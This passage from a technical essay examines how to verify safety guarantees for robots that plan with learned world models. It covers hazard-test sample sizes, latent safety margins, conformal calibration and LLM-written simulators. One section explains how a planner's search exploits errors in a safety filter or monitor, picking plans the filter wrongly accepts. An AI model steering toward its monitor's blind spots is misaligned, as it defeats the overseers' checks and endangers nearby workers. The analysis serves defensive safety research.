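The easiest way to give a hazard more influence is to show the model the existing examples more often. If the warehouse team repeated each occupied frame 50 times, about 1% of the training frames would be occupied. In the linear example, the hazard's variance would rise from 0.02 to 0.98, almost equal to the nuisance's variance. The threshold in the second calculation would fall from 9.5β to 5.6β. But the repeated frames would still show the same few encounters, and the model would learn that people appear 50 times as often as they do.

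Hansen and Wang tested a milder version on 200 simulated tasks, some of which had far more footage than others. Sampling every task equally often, instead of every frame, improved predictions modestly, by 0.88 decibels on a standard measure of image quality. Changing the sampling worked better than changing the weights in the loss.

New data helped more, but only if it covered the right situations. The model was adapted to ten unseen tasks with 50 recordings of each, and a planner's performance was then scored from 0 to 1. Without new recordings, the planner scored 0.276. Recordings of random actions reduced this to 0.228. Recordings chosen because the model's warning signals were high raised it to 0.325, and recordings of people or expert programs raised it to 0.362. A real robot can't drive at people to collect data on uncertain situations, so its makers would have to choose and stage the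 scenes themselves.

Labels can also shape the encoder directly. *Beyond the Beep* (2026) describes BADAS-2.0, a collision-warning system built by starting from V-JEPA 2 and training the whole network on labelled clips that include collisions and near-collisions. This trains the encoder to retain information that helps predict a crash. It also changes the latents, so an auditor would have to repeat any earlier probing.

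Staging real accidents is difficult and risky, as *Safety-Critical Learning for Long-Tail Events* (2025) points out. This is easier in a warehouse than on a public road, because a team can close an aisle and use a dummy on a cart. Simulators and video generators can produce many more cases, but *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that generated hazards may cover only a narrow set of situations and contain artefacts that harm a model's calibration. A model trained on them could learn to recognize generated people instead of real ones.

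The value of generated data has to be tested on each kind of hazard. *OpenLongTail* (2026), which generates rare driving scenes, reports simulated collisions by type of event. For two of its training mixtures, the collision rate averaged 5.6%, but it was 12.5% at complex intersections and zero in events involving cyclists, uncommon vehicles or roadworks. The average alone doesn't show where the collisions happened, and the 12.5% could reflect a single collision in eight runs.

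### How many hazard cases a test needs

If a detector misses a share m of hazards, the chance that it misses none in n independent cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. For m = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.049. An auditor who tests 300 independent hazard cases and finds no misses can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. More generally, if an auditor finds no misses and n is reasonably large, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/n.

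| Independent cases, none missed | Upper limit on the miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 89 | 3.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Successive frames of one worker are almost copies of each other, so the 200 occupied warehouse frames are not independent. If they were, a perfect result would put an upper limit of 1.5% on the miss rate. If the frames come from 20 encounters, the limit is 14%. If some of those encounters are the same worker walking back and forth, there may be only ten independent events, and the limit rises to 26%.

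Small samples also limit the published tests. The filter lifted the wax pan in 20 out of 20 trials, and its paper reports a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 100% for the success rate. The van chose to brake in all 30 frames, but these came from only six crossings by the dummy, so the upper limit on its failure rate is 39%. *Beyond the Beep* has a much larger test set, with 888 clips of rare events in ten groups such as pedestrians, fog and snow. If the groups were equal in size, each would have about 89 clips. A system that missed no events in one group would then have an upper limit of about 3.3% on its miss rate for that group.

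Each miss increases the number of cases needed to show a miss rate below 1%, to about 473 with one miss and 628 with two. The auditor must choose the number of cases before starting, because testing until the result looks good makes the stated confidence too high.

At 20 encounters per million frames, the warehouse team would have to record 15 million frames to collect 300 natural encounters, and couldn't use any of those frames for training. Staging encounters is faster, but the people, clothing, lighting and positions have to vary as they would in normal operation, because 300 passes by the same dummy in the same vest are not 300 independent cases. Even then, the limit applies to the average miss rate across all cases, so a detector could meet it while missing most people in dark coats if they were only 1 in 200 cases. Testing a separate 1% limit for people in dark coats would take another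 300 cases.

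## What a safety proof is worth when it rests on a learned concept

Suppose tests indicate that the warehouse probe g misses at most 1% of occupied frames. A verifier then proves that the controller never drives forward when g returns 1. The robot's makers want to combine the measurement and the proof into one statement about how often the robot will endanger somebody.

### The chain from the warehouse to the proof

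The safety argument connects the real state s to the action a in five steps. The camera turns s into a frame x, the encoder gives z = h(x), the latent dynamics predicts f(z, a), the probe returns 0 for that prediction, and the controller therefore takes a. Every step must be correct for the argument to guarantee that the real path is clear.

| Link | What has to hold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| State to frame | The camera shows anyone in the path or about to enter it | Assumed, or measured with a second sensor |
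| Frame to latent | Occupied and clear scenes get different latents | Measured |
| Latent to predicted latent | The prediction keeps the person, and in the right place | Measured |
| Predicted latent to concept | g returns 1 whenever the path will be occupied | Measured |
| Concept to action | The controller never takes a when g returns 1 | Proved |

One test can cover the first four links together if it runs g on predicted latents and takes its labels from a ceiling camera.

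A guarantee for one part of a safety system may also not cover the next part. In *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025), a user shows the robot a picture of a situation to avoid, and the robot measures how similar its latent is to the picture's. Calibration guarantees that a threshold on this similarity score detects a chosen share of failures. But *AnySafe*, like other latent safety filters, acts on a learned look-ahead value. Agrawal and colleagues apply the same threshold to that value and say they assume its errors are small.

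### What the proof adds to a miss rate

The warehouse camera records ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour. A person is in the path in 0.02% of them, or 7.2 hazard frames an hour. With a miss rate of at most 1%, the expected number of missed hazard frames is at most 0.072 an hour, or about one every 14 hours.

Suppose the proof shows that the controller will break its rule at most once in a million hours. Adding this to the measured part raises the limit from 0.072 to 0.072001 failures an hour. Proving that the controller never breaks its rule would therefore lower the total by only about one part in 72,000.

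The count changes if the misses are whole encounters instead of scattered frames. The footage contains 0.72 encounters an hour, so missing 1% of them would mean one undetected person every 139 hours.

To match the proof's standard, the probe could miss only about 1.4 encounters in a million. By the same rule that requires 300 cases for a 1% limit, demonstrating that rate would take about 2.2 million independent encounters without a miss. At their natural rate, that many encounters would take three million hours to occur. Running the robot for three million hours without an accident would establish the same failure rate without the proof.

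The proof is still useful, because it rules out a controller that drives into people whom g has detected. The makers can then concentrate their tests on the first four links.

### States that share a latent

Better training of g may not lower the miss rate, because the encoder may map an occupied aisle and an empty one to the same latent value z, and no g can then tell them apart. A monitor or proof whose only information about the warehouse is z has the same limit. The robot must then treat both aisles the same way, so it either stops for the empty one or drives at the person in the other.

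Watching the latent over time helps only if the information the encoder discards eventually affects it. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) construct a system in which it never does. The state has two variables, and the encoder keeps only the first. The system becomes less safe as the second grows. If this hidden variable starts at zero, it stays there, but if it starts slightly higher, it grows without limit. The latents are identical in both cases, and the latent model predicts them without error, so a monitor of prediction error detects nothing.

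A more physical example is a cart that balances a pole on a track extending two metres each way. The encoder records the pole's angle and rotation but not the cart's position or speed. Two runs in which the pole moved identically but the cart moved differently had identical latents throughout. The cart ran off one end of the track after 9.0 seconds in one run and off the opposite end after 1.8 seconds in the other.

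No safety certificate based on the latent can exist if a hidden quantity never shows up in the latent, grows by itself, and keeps making the system less safe. If the loss of safety levels off, a cautious certificate can include a margin for the worst case. For linear systems, and under some technical conditions, Mootz and colleagues prove that a finite margin is enough exactly when safety doesn't depend on any hidden quantity that grows by itself. Engineers can check this condition with matrix calculations before training a controller.

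A finite margin can still be too large to use. If the encoder does not represent people at all, the margin has to cover the whole difference between an empty aisle and a collision, and the robot may never move.

### Two margins for latent barrier functions

A latent barrier function b(z) is positive where the controller may operate and shrinks as the system approaches danger. The controller has to choose actions for which, according to the latent model,

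db/dt ≥ −αb.

As b approaches zero, this allows it to fall only ever more slowly, so it never becomes negative.

Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, work out what happens when the model is slightly wrong. Let γ be the largest difference between the latent's true rate of change and the predicted one, and let L be the most that b can change per unit of movement in the latent. The guarantee for the real system weakens to

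db/dt ≥ −αb − Lγ.

Now b can become negative, but it can't fall below −Lγ/α, the value at which the right-hand side is zero. If b is measured in metres, with Lγ = 0.2 metres per second and α = 2 per second, the barrier needs a margin of 10 centimetres.

This implies real safety only if no unsafe state maps to a latent with b ≥ −Lγ/α. Lutkus and colleagues note that this requirement also excludes safe states that share a latent with an unsafe one. In the system with the growing hidden variable, every latent has an unsafe state that maps to it, so no latent meets the requirement.

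Mootz and colleagues account for the fibres with a second margin, the fibre defect D, which is the most that true safety can drop between a chosen reference state and any other reachable state with the same latent. If b doesn't overstate safety at the reference states, true safety never falls below −(Lγ/α + D). The designer then has to raise the barrier by Lγ/α + D and verify it again.

They estimated both margins for 60 small encoders of the cart and pole, half of them trained with an extra term that made the cart's position readable from the latent. This term reduced the median fibre defect from 0.80 to 0.03, on a scale where safety is 1 at the centre of the track and 0 at either end. With the main setting of α, the margins left a region for the bound to cover in 29 of the 30 encoders trained with the term. Of the encoders trained without it, 29 kept the cart on the track, and the margins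 left no such region for any of them.

The model error γ averaged 1.29 with the extra term and 0.96 without it, so a developer who looked only at prediction error might have preferred the encoders that failed to represent the cart.

The theorems give valid bounds, but γ and D are worst cases over every reachable state, and sampling can measure them only in the states tested. Mootz and colleagues therefore offer their estimates as a diagnosis rather than a certificate. Their encoders also received the true state, which a model working from camera images does not have.

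### Measuring overlap from logged actions

Computing a fibre defect requires the true state and a numerical measure of safety. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) replaces the defect with a count that needs only logged actions, each labelled safe or hazardous by its outcome.

A fibre, the set of states that an encoder maps to the same latent, is called contaminated for an action if the action is safe from one of its states and hazardous from another. Any filter that uses only the latent and the action is wrong about at least one of those two states. A second encoder can separate them if the first one dropped the information that distinguishes them, but not if both states produce the same sensor readings. In the wax experiment of *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, a new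 encoder for the colour camera could have recovered only the little information about temperature that the images contained.

Real latents are continuous, so two logged frames almost never have exactly the same one. Mootz and colleagues therefore group similar latents and actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard. Here is a small invented log with three cells:

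| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0 |
| B | 300 | 4 |
| C | 100 | 16 |

A filter that gives one answer per cell and accepts none of these hazards must refuse every action in B and C. This includes 400 of the 1,000 safe actions, so the overlap is 40%. The filter refuses the 300 safe actions in B because of only four hazards.

The same argument proves the general case. Let cell j contain aⱼ safe actions and bⱼ hazards. To accept no hazards, the filter must refuse every cell with bⱼ > 0, so it also refuses at least Σaⱼ safe actions, summed over those cells. Dividing this sum by the total number of safe actions gives the overlap. A filter that refuses only those cells reaches this minimum.

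The overlap depends on the size of the cells. If every cell held a single action, the overlap would be zero for any encoder, so an auditor should compare latents only at the same resolution. A trained classifier can also label actions in the same cell differently, so it may refuse fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests.

### Conformal calibration and exchangeability

Real filters usually give each action a danger score and refuse it if the score reaches a threshold τ. Conformal calibration chooses τ so that the filter accepts a new hazard with a probability of at most δ:

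1. Collect n hazards that played no part in training the encoder or the classifier.
2. Compute their scores and sort them from lowest to highest.
3. Let k be δ(n + 1), rounded down, and set τ to the k-th lowest score.

The filter misses a new hazard only if the hazard's score is below τ. If the new hazard is like the others, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores. The chance that it is among the k lowest is therefore at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than δ. With 598 hazards and δ = 2%, k is 11.

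Since k must be at least 1, a small δ requires many hazards. A 1% limit requires at least 99 hazards. The warehouse has 20 encounters, and if the auditor takes one frame from each, the lowest possible δ is 1/21, or 4.8%.

The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new hazard with any of the old ones would not change the probabilities. This assumption fails if ten frames show the same worker, if calibration happens in one warehouse and driving in another, or if someone adjusts the classifier after looking at the calibration scores. Like the limit from 300 cases, this limit is an average, but it is taken over possible calibration sets as well as new hazards.

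### Three places to use the safety labels

Mootz and colleagues compared three ways of building a filter. The first trains a classifier on the latents of a finished world model. The second adds the safety labels to the training of the world model itself. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate encoder on the labels that only the filter uses.

The team tested the filters in a simulated maze where a planner steers a ball to a goal. A block stands in a random place, and only the camera shows it. If the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes. The data consisted of 3,000 episodes of random actions, and the team calibrated all three filters to δ = 2%. They also built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other.

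| Result (%) | Classifier on the world model | Labels in the world model's training | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97 | 94–96 | 44–46 |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15.3 | 11.6 | 2.9 |
| Scene pairs told apart | 0 | 10 | 86 |
| Safe actions refused | 30 | 32 | 16 |
| Goals reached with the planner | 39 | 32 | 72 |
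| Episodes ending in contact with a wall | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Episodes ending in contact with the block | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of its goals, but 37% of episodes ended against a wall and 11% against the block.

The first filter accepted only 1.8% of all hazards even though it could not detect the block. Most hazards involved walls, which a filter can avoid by knowing where the ball is. In the same way, a filter in the warehouse could meet a 2% limit on collisions of every kind while missing a much larger share of people. The makers should therefore calibrate it on encounters with people alone.

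The block was visible in the images, but the world model's encoder had discarded it. Adding the labels to its training hardly helped, perhaps because predicting the next latent still dominated it, though the paper doesn't test this.

The separate encoder has the best overall record, but its filter allowed more wall contacts than the other two. Those two filters avoided some contacts by stopping the ball, which left it stranded in 61% and 68% of episodes, compared with 22% for the separate encoder. The refusals also depend on how well the classifier learned. The same kind of classifier refused 26% of safe actions when given the full true state, compared with 16% for the separate encoder. The comparison covers one maze and one world model.

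### How a planner finds the errors

The team calibrated these filters on random actions and left planner-proposed actions to future work. The difference matters because a planner compares many actions and picks the one with the best predicted result.

Suppose 100 candidate plans cross a spot where somebody is standing, and g misses the person in each with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one plan looks clear is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If that route is the shortest, the planner will choose it, so the robot would choose a dangerous plan in 63% of such scenes, even though the error rate for a plan picked at random is 1%. Errors about the same person are usually correlated, which lowers this figure. But planners often examine thousands of candidates and concentrate each round of search on the ones that scored best, which raises it.

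Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this effect in released world models. One common planner, the cross-entropy method, tries 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted outcomes are closest to the goal, and samples the next 300 around them. It does this for 30 rounds. The team executed the planner's plan after every round to see whether it worked.

In a task with two rooms joined by a door, the planner's success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds. It fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60, while the predicted results kept improving. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that the planner had solved at some point.

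In seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plans failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems solved earlier in the search. In the other six, they failed on at most 8%. Longer search is therefore not always harmful, but an auditor has to test each combination. These were failures to reach a goal, and no safety probe was involved. The same selection would act on g if the planner used g to rule out routes. The auditor could test for this by staging the chosen plan after each round with a dummy in the aisle.

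The controller's design also matters. In the maze, the planner proposed an action without knowing the filter's score, so it wasn't searching for the filter's mistakes. If g is part of the planner's own objective, every round of search favours plans that g wrongly accepts. A latent safety filter can create a similar problem when it looks for the fallback action with the highest predicted safety. Seo and colleagues warn that over-optimistic predictions can keep the filter from preventing failures, even of kinds it was trained on.

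The makers could restore the conformal bound by calibrating on hazards among the planner's own proposals. They would have to repeat this whenever they changed the planner or the world model. If the planner also uses the filter's threshold, choosing a new threshold changes the proposals, so the hazards used for calibration are no longer exchangeable with the new ones.

### Run-time checks and additional probes

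Margins and conformal calibration can give a bound if their assumptions hold. Run-time checks and extra probes usually give only evidence, unless someone calibrates the whole combination on hazards.

After a search, a monitor that examines only the predicted future has little information for telling failed plans from successful ones. Tian and colleagues tested several scores based on the predicted future alone. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best one reached 0.56 in the two-room task and 0.63 in a task with a robot arm and a cube. The predicted end of a failed plan usually looked as familiar as a real frame.

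Their own check uses a small network to estimate, from two consecutive predicted states, the sum of the five actions between them. If this estimate differs from the planned sum, the planner adds a penalty. Success after 30 rounds in the two-room task rose from 39% to 76%, with 0.2% more computing time. This is good evidence that the repair helps, but nearly a quarter of the final plans still failed, and the method does not guarantee a maximum failure rate.

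A second probe helps much less when both probes miss the same hazards. If two probes each miss 1% of hazards independently, they both miss only 0.01%, and the warehouse figure drops to 0.00072 missed frames an hour. But if half of each probe's misses are people whose latents match those of an empty aisle, two probes that read this latent will both miss all of them, and the joint miss rate stays just above 0.5%. Without evidence of independence, the makers can claim only the lower of the two individual miss rates.

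A separate encoder avoids shared fibres in the world model but still depends on the same camera. Two encoders trained on the same labels can also both reproduce the annotators' mistakes, as the human simulator does in the diamond example. A pressure mat or a laser scanner would fail for different reasons. The makers should still measure how often all the detectors miss the same person, because multiplying the separate miss rates assumes that the misses are independent, which the makers need to show.

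### Defining concepts with a vision-language model

Another proposal is to define a concept with a vision-language model, trained on huge numbers of captioned images. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) uses CLIP, which turns images and captions into vectors and places matching pairs close together. An image's score for "wheels" is the similarity between its vector and the average vector of several captions about wheels. A specification can then require "wheels" to score higher than "ears" whenever a classifier outputs "truck".

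To check another network, they fit a linear map from its latents to CLIP's vectors. A solver then searches a box of latent values for a point that the network classifies as a truck although "ears" scores higher. If there is no such point, the property holds throughout the box. Each search took at most a few seconds because the solver needed only the network's last layer and the linear map.

These are real proofs, but Mangal and colleagues state that they are sound only relative to CLIP's version of the concepts. The proofs also depend on the linear map from the other network's latents to CLIP's vectors, which was measured to explain 79% of the variance in those vectors. In one case, CLIP recognized a plane when given the image directly, but identified it as a ship when given the other network's mapped latents.

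The properties also held only in small regions. Some of the boxes with no violations had shrunk to a single valid input. Larger boxes contain latents that no real image would produce, and nobody knows how to describe the set of realistic inputs exactly. In the guaranteed safe AI framework, this is a Level 4 specification, in which a learned component defines the terms.

The meaning of a learned concept can change with the choice of vision-language model. *If CLIP Could Talk* (2024) found that different models prioritize different attributes when they represent similar concepts. Two proofs of "no person in the path" could therefore rule out different scenes if they rely on different models.

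Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, later used the same comparisons as a run-time monitor. The monitor compared each image's pattern of concept scores with the patterns typical of right and wrong classifications. It caught 16% of ordinary misclassifications overall and passed 95% of correctly classified images. The paper also reports catching between 50% and 100% of the errors in each class, which cannot average to 16%, so the figures must come from different calculations. All of them are imprecise because the test included only about 40 misclassified images.

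For the warehouse, captions could save the work of labelling frames to train g. The team would still have to stage encounters with people, because the captions provide no estimate of how often the resulting definition misses somebody.

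## Having AI write a formal world model that people can read

Engineers could start from variables whose meaning people have agreed on and have AI write the rest of the model around them, instead of auditing a trained network's latents. If this worked, the resulting model would reach Level 3 of the guaranteed safe AI ranking.

### The Open Agency Architecture

David Dalrymple (davidad), later lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, sketched such a plan in 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He separated four jobs: learning how the world works, finding out what people want, planning, and acting. AI services called modellers would do most of the first job. They would write purely descriptive models in a formal language and extend them piece by piece, while people did "something more like code review" and gave feedback in ordinary words.

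A version-control system would record who had reviewed each piece, where reviewers deferred to one another and where they disagreed. Some of the modellers would also search for sequences of events that the formal model allows but people would find very surprising, such as a pallet passing through a shelf in the warehouse.

The plan depends on what davidad calls the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis, that a group of people can fully understand a model accurate enough for the task. The model doesn't have to be exact, because it can use a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. A proof then has to hold for every distribution P in the set C:

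max over P in C of P(harm) ≤ δ.

Suppose experts agree only that a worker steps out from behind a given shelf on 0% to 5% of the robot's passes, and that the robot then fails to stop at most 1% of the time. The worst case is 0.05 × 0.01, or one collision in 2,000 passes.

### Safeguarded AI and its change of course

ARIA, a British public agency that funds ambitious research, turned these ideas into a programme directed by Dalrymple. The programme has £59m in funding, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified gatekeepers.

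In November 2025 the programme cancelled its machine-learning strand, which was meant to develop specialized AI for this workflow. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the strand's £18m to tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped a planned funding round for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, where Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

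Nora Ammann has since become director, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. Ammann's May 2026 programme thesis, in *Safeguarded AI*, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Ammann also writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so the remaining risk lies there and people have to audit those parts most carefully. Ammann wants tools that help them by finding edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

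The turn to cybersecurity makes sense for a programme that has to finish by the end of 2027, but it postpones the hardest part of the warehouse problem, which is working out the values of variables from camera images. A firewall's inputs are already digital, so a variable such as "this packet came from port 443" can be read directly. Robots that work around people appear in the thesis only on a list of possible applications.

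### How a language model writes and repairs a world model

Researchers have tested the idea on a smaller scale by having language models write simulators of games. The language model is then the author of the world model and not the world model itself, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, put it. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, use this procedure:

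1. Play a few games at random and record every state, action and next state.
2. Give a language model the recordings and the rules in plain English, and ask for Python functions that compute the legal moves, the next state, the reward and the end of the game.
3. Turn each recorded transition into tests. A test runs the program on the recorded state and action and compares its output with what happened.
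4. Send the error messages from failed tests back to the language model for a corrected program, until every test passes or the budget runs out.
5. Choose moves with a search algorithm that uses the program to try out many possible continuations.

This agent played ten games, four of them invented for the study, and matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine. Gemini chose its moves directly, without a program.

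The repair loop builds on earlier systems such as WorldCoder (2024), which keeps a tree of candidate programs and chooses which one to improve at each step. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), prediction needs no further calls to the language model once the program exists. WorldCoder can also adapt to a new environment by editing its code, according to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026). An auditor could review such an edit line by line, whereas retraining a neural world model may change every latent.

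### From gridworlds to Atari

WorldCoder searches for a single program that describes the whole environment, and *PoE-World* (2025) reports that this approach works poorly beyond simple gridworlds. PoE-World instead combines many small programs, each covering one regularity. It used a short demonstration to build models of Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge, a maze of ladders, ropes and moving skulls.

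OneLife, by Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *One Life to Learn*, gives each small program a precondition and an effect. For example, a law about zombies applies only when a zombie is present, and predicts only what the zombie does. If law i gives outcome v the probability φᵢ(v) and has weight θᵢ, the laws that apply combine as

p(v) ∝ Πᵢ φᵢ(v)^θᵢ.

The weights come from the recorded data, so wrong laws end up with little influence. An auditor cannot judge such a model by reading its laws one at a time. Suppose two laws, both with weight 1, give a worker a 30% and a 10% chance of stepping into the aisle. The combined chance is 0.3 × 0.1 / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9), or 4.5%, which is lower than either law gives alone. A single law that gives the step zero probability rules it out, whatever the others predict.

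Khan and colleagues tested OneLife on a survival game in which monsters move at random. The agent saw one episode and received no goals or rewards. For each test transition, the model had to rank the true next state against six to ten impossible ones. The table also gives the mean reciprocal rank (1 if the true state always comes first, 0.5 if it always comes second) and the number of corrections a predicted state needs, divided by the number of elements in the state.

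| Method | True state ranked first | Mean reciprocal rank | Corrections needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.5% | 0.322 | 81% |
| WorldCoder | 0.0% | 0.264 | 18% |
| OneLife's laws, PoE-World's weighting | 10.8% | 0.351 | 7.1% |
| OneLife's laws, no weighting | 13.0% | 0.429 | 5.7% |
| OneLife | 18.7% | 0.479 | 5.8% |

WorldCoder assumes a deterministic world, which explains some of its poor result. OneLife ranked an impossible state first more than four times out of five. Even so, it picked the better of two plans in all three planning scenarios, where plans averaged about 18 steps. A rough model was enough because the plans differed greatly (for example, fighting zombies at once or making a sword first). Proving that a robot never hits anybody would need a much more accurate model.

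*Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng et al., 2026) returns to a single complete program. In Montezuma's Revenge, its program predicted the player's exact position after eight frames of the chosen action 48.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% for PoE-World. But a language model planner completed five of eight subgoals whether it used either program or the real game. A different planner completed all eight with the real game and five with either program. These are single runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

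The position score covers only the player, because Dong and colleagues consider the other objects easier to predict. In a warehouse, the equivalent score would measure where the robot ends up but not where the workers do. Mind-Studio's programs are also deterministic, so an action that looks safe in the preview can fail when an enemy moves at random.

### Ten lines for the warehouse

Here is an invented example of a program that a language model might write for the warehouse robot. Positions are in metres from the robot's front, and the robot is 60 centimetres wide.

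```
 1  DT, BRAKE, WALK = 0.1, 2.0, 1.6     # s, m/s², m/s
 2  def person_in_path(robot, people):
 3      reach = robot.speed ** 2 / (2 * BRAKE)
 4      return any(0 <= p.ahead <= reach and abs(p.side) <= 0.8 for p in people)
 5  def step(robot, people, action):
 6      change = DT * (1.0 if action == "drive" else -BRAKE)
 7      robot.speed = max(0, robot.speed + change)
 8      for p in people:
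 9          p.ahead -= robot.speed * DT
10      return robot, people
```

Anyone who knows some Python and some physics can check it against the written rule for "occupied".

| Line | What it states | What an auditor should notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Braking and walking speeds | A loaded robot may brake less sharply. No later line uses WALK. |
| 2 | The concept depends on a list of people | An empty list gives "clear", even if the camera has failed. |
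| 3 | The stopping distance, 1 metre at 2 m/s | It leaves out the delay before braking. A tenth of a second adds 20 centimetres. |
| 4 | Half the robot's width plus half a metre on each side | It tests one point per person, so an arm in the strip doesn't count, although the rule says it should. |
| 5 | The state is the robot and the people | Shelves are missing, and so is steering. |
| 6 | Every command except "drive" brakes | This is a safe default. |
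| 7 | Speed cannot fall below zero | There is no top speed, so long predictions will be too fast. |
| 8–9 | People get closer only because the robot moves | Everybody stands still. |
| 10 | The new state | Lines 7 and 9 have overwritten the old one. |

The error in lines 8 and 9 could injure somebody. At 2 m/s the robot needs one second to stop. If a worker two metres to the side starts walking towards the robot's path, they enter the strip after 0.75 seconds, but the program predicts that the path will stay clear.

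The overwriting is harder to spot. If a planner tries "drive" and then "brake" from what should be the same state, the second trial starts where the first one ended. Tests on single transitions would miss this because each starts from a fresh copy of the state. They would reveal the motionless workers if anybody walked during the recordings, but would reveal the missing arm only if somebody had reached into the strip and that moment was labeled correctly.

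It would take far more work to find comparable faults in 360,448 unlabelled numbers.

### Rules missing from both the tests and the program

A program can pass every test and still lack a rule that matters. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) added a tiebreak to a small board game. The tiebreak decided 2.5% of games between random players but about half of those between players who searched ahead. A program written without it agreed with every recorded transition in its tests, but the agent that planned with this program scored 40.4% over 4,800 games, compared with 49.5% for an agent using the true rules.

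If a random run triggers a rule with probability r, N runs all miss it with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. A test of 300 runs has a 74% chance of missing a hazard that arises in one warehouse run out of 1,000. Aguilar Martín multiplies the probability of a miss by the harm the missing rule does in use to get the expected damage.

More recordings did not solve the problem. The language models did not work out the missing rule even from examples that showed it at work, although they coded it correctly when the instructions stated it. The models were versions of GPT-5.4 from March 2026, and stronger ones may infer more. OneLife derived its laws from recordings alone, but its procedure has the language model explain every observed change separately.

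Reading the program is most useful here, because a reviewer who knows that forklifts have right of way can see that the program omits this rule. But the reviewer has to know the rule, and a missing line is easier to overlook than a wrong one.

### Setting person_in_path from pixels

The ten-line program receives `people` as a ready-made list. In the warehouse, a detector has to produce that list from camera frames. The detector's miss rate limits any proof, just as the probe's miss rate does.

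Published systems mostly avoid this step. Khan and colleagues note that earlier work on such models assumes access to a state already divided into objects, and they rebuilt their survival game to supply one. Atari researchers can get such a state only because others wrote software that reads the objects from the game's memory. Mind-Studio uses that software, though it can take static scenery such as walls from screenshots. *Code World Model* (Chen, Lin and Zhang, August 2026) goes from code to images instead. A coding agent keeps the state of an imaginary world in a program and a video model draws it, so the system doesn't have to recognize anything in the images.

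Card games resemble the warehouse more closely because part of the state is hidden. Lehrach and colleagues have the language model write a second function, which proposes a hidden history that fits what a player has seen. In their hardest setting, the true hidden cards are never available, even in training, so the tests check only that running the program on the proposed history reproduces the player's observations. A warehouse program could represent the space behind a shelf as empty when a worker is standing there and still pass such a test, because the image is the same either way.

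Tests on transitions cannot detect errors in this second function, which links states to observations. Aguilar Martín proves this from the form of the tests, which only compare one full state with the next. In a version of tic-tac-toe that hides part of the board, a program scored perfectly on transitions but gave the right observation in 2% of cases and the right set of possible hidden states in 18%.

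Checks on the second function itself can also miss rare cases. In a game that Aguilar Martín built for the purpose, a faulty function passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random runs, and the agent that relied on it lost every time. Replacing one random run with one by a competent planner exposed the fault. The warehouse test runs should therefore include routes that the robot's own planner chooses.

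### Statements in natural language as latent variables

Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who founded the non-profit LawZero, proposes a different way to give variables their meaning. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, he describes a system in which each latent variable is a statement such as "a person is in the robot's path". A neural network estimates the probability that the statement is true, given some context and all the training data. Nobody has to label examples for every statement, because the network is supposed to generalize from other statements in the same language.

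The training text has to separate established facts from claims people have made. A preprocessing step that Bengio calls truthification keeps a proved theorem as a plain statement but rewrites a tweet that asserts X as "someone wrote X". An auditor can then ask whether X is true rather than what a person would say about it. The diamond guard's reporter could fail to learn this distinction.

Bengio doesn't claim to solve that problem completely. The network may answer "unknown" even when it has learned the answer, but he argues that with enough data and computing power its confident answers can be trusted. The robot would treat "unknown" as unsafe. Questions about the future become statements about probabilities that are either true or false, such as "the chance of a collision is between 0.90 and 0.95".

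The guarantee holds only in the limit, and a warehouse with 20 recorded encounters is far from that limit. Bengio also says he cannot rule out that a statement's meaning drifts during training, and suggests comparing that meaning with the one an ordinary language model gives the statement. This would detect a large drift, but the meaning an ordinary model gives "in the path" may not settle whether an arm counts. And although the variables have readable names, a neural network still computes their values.

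### Using a structure in unintended ways

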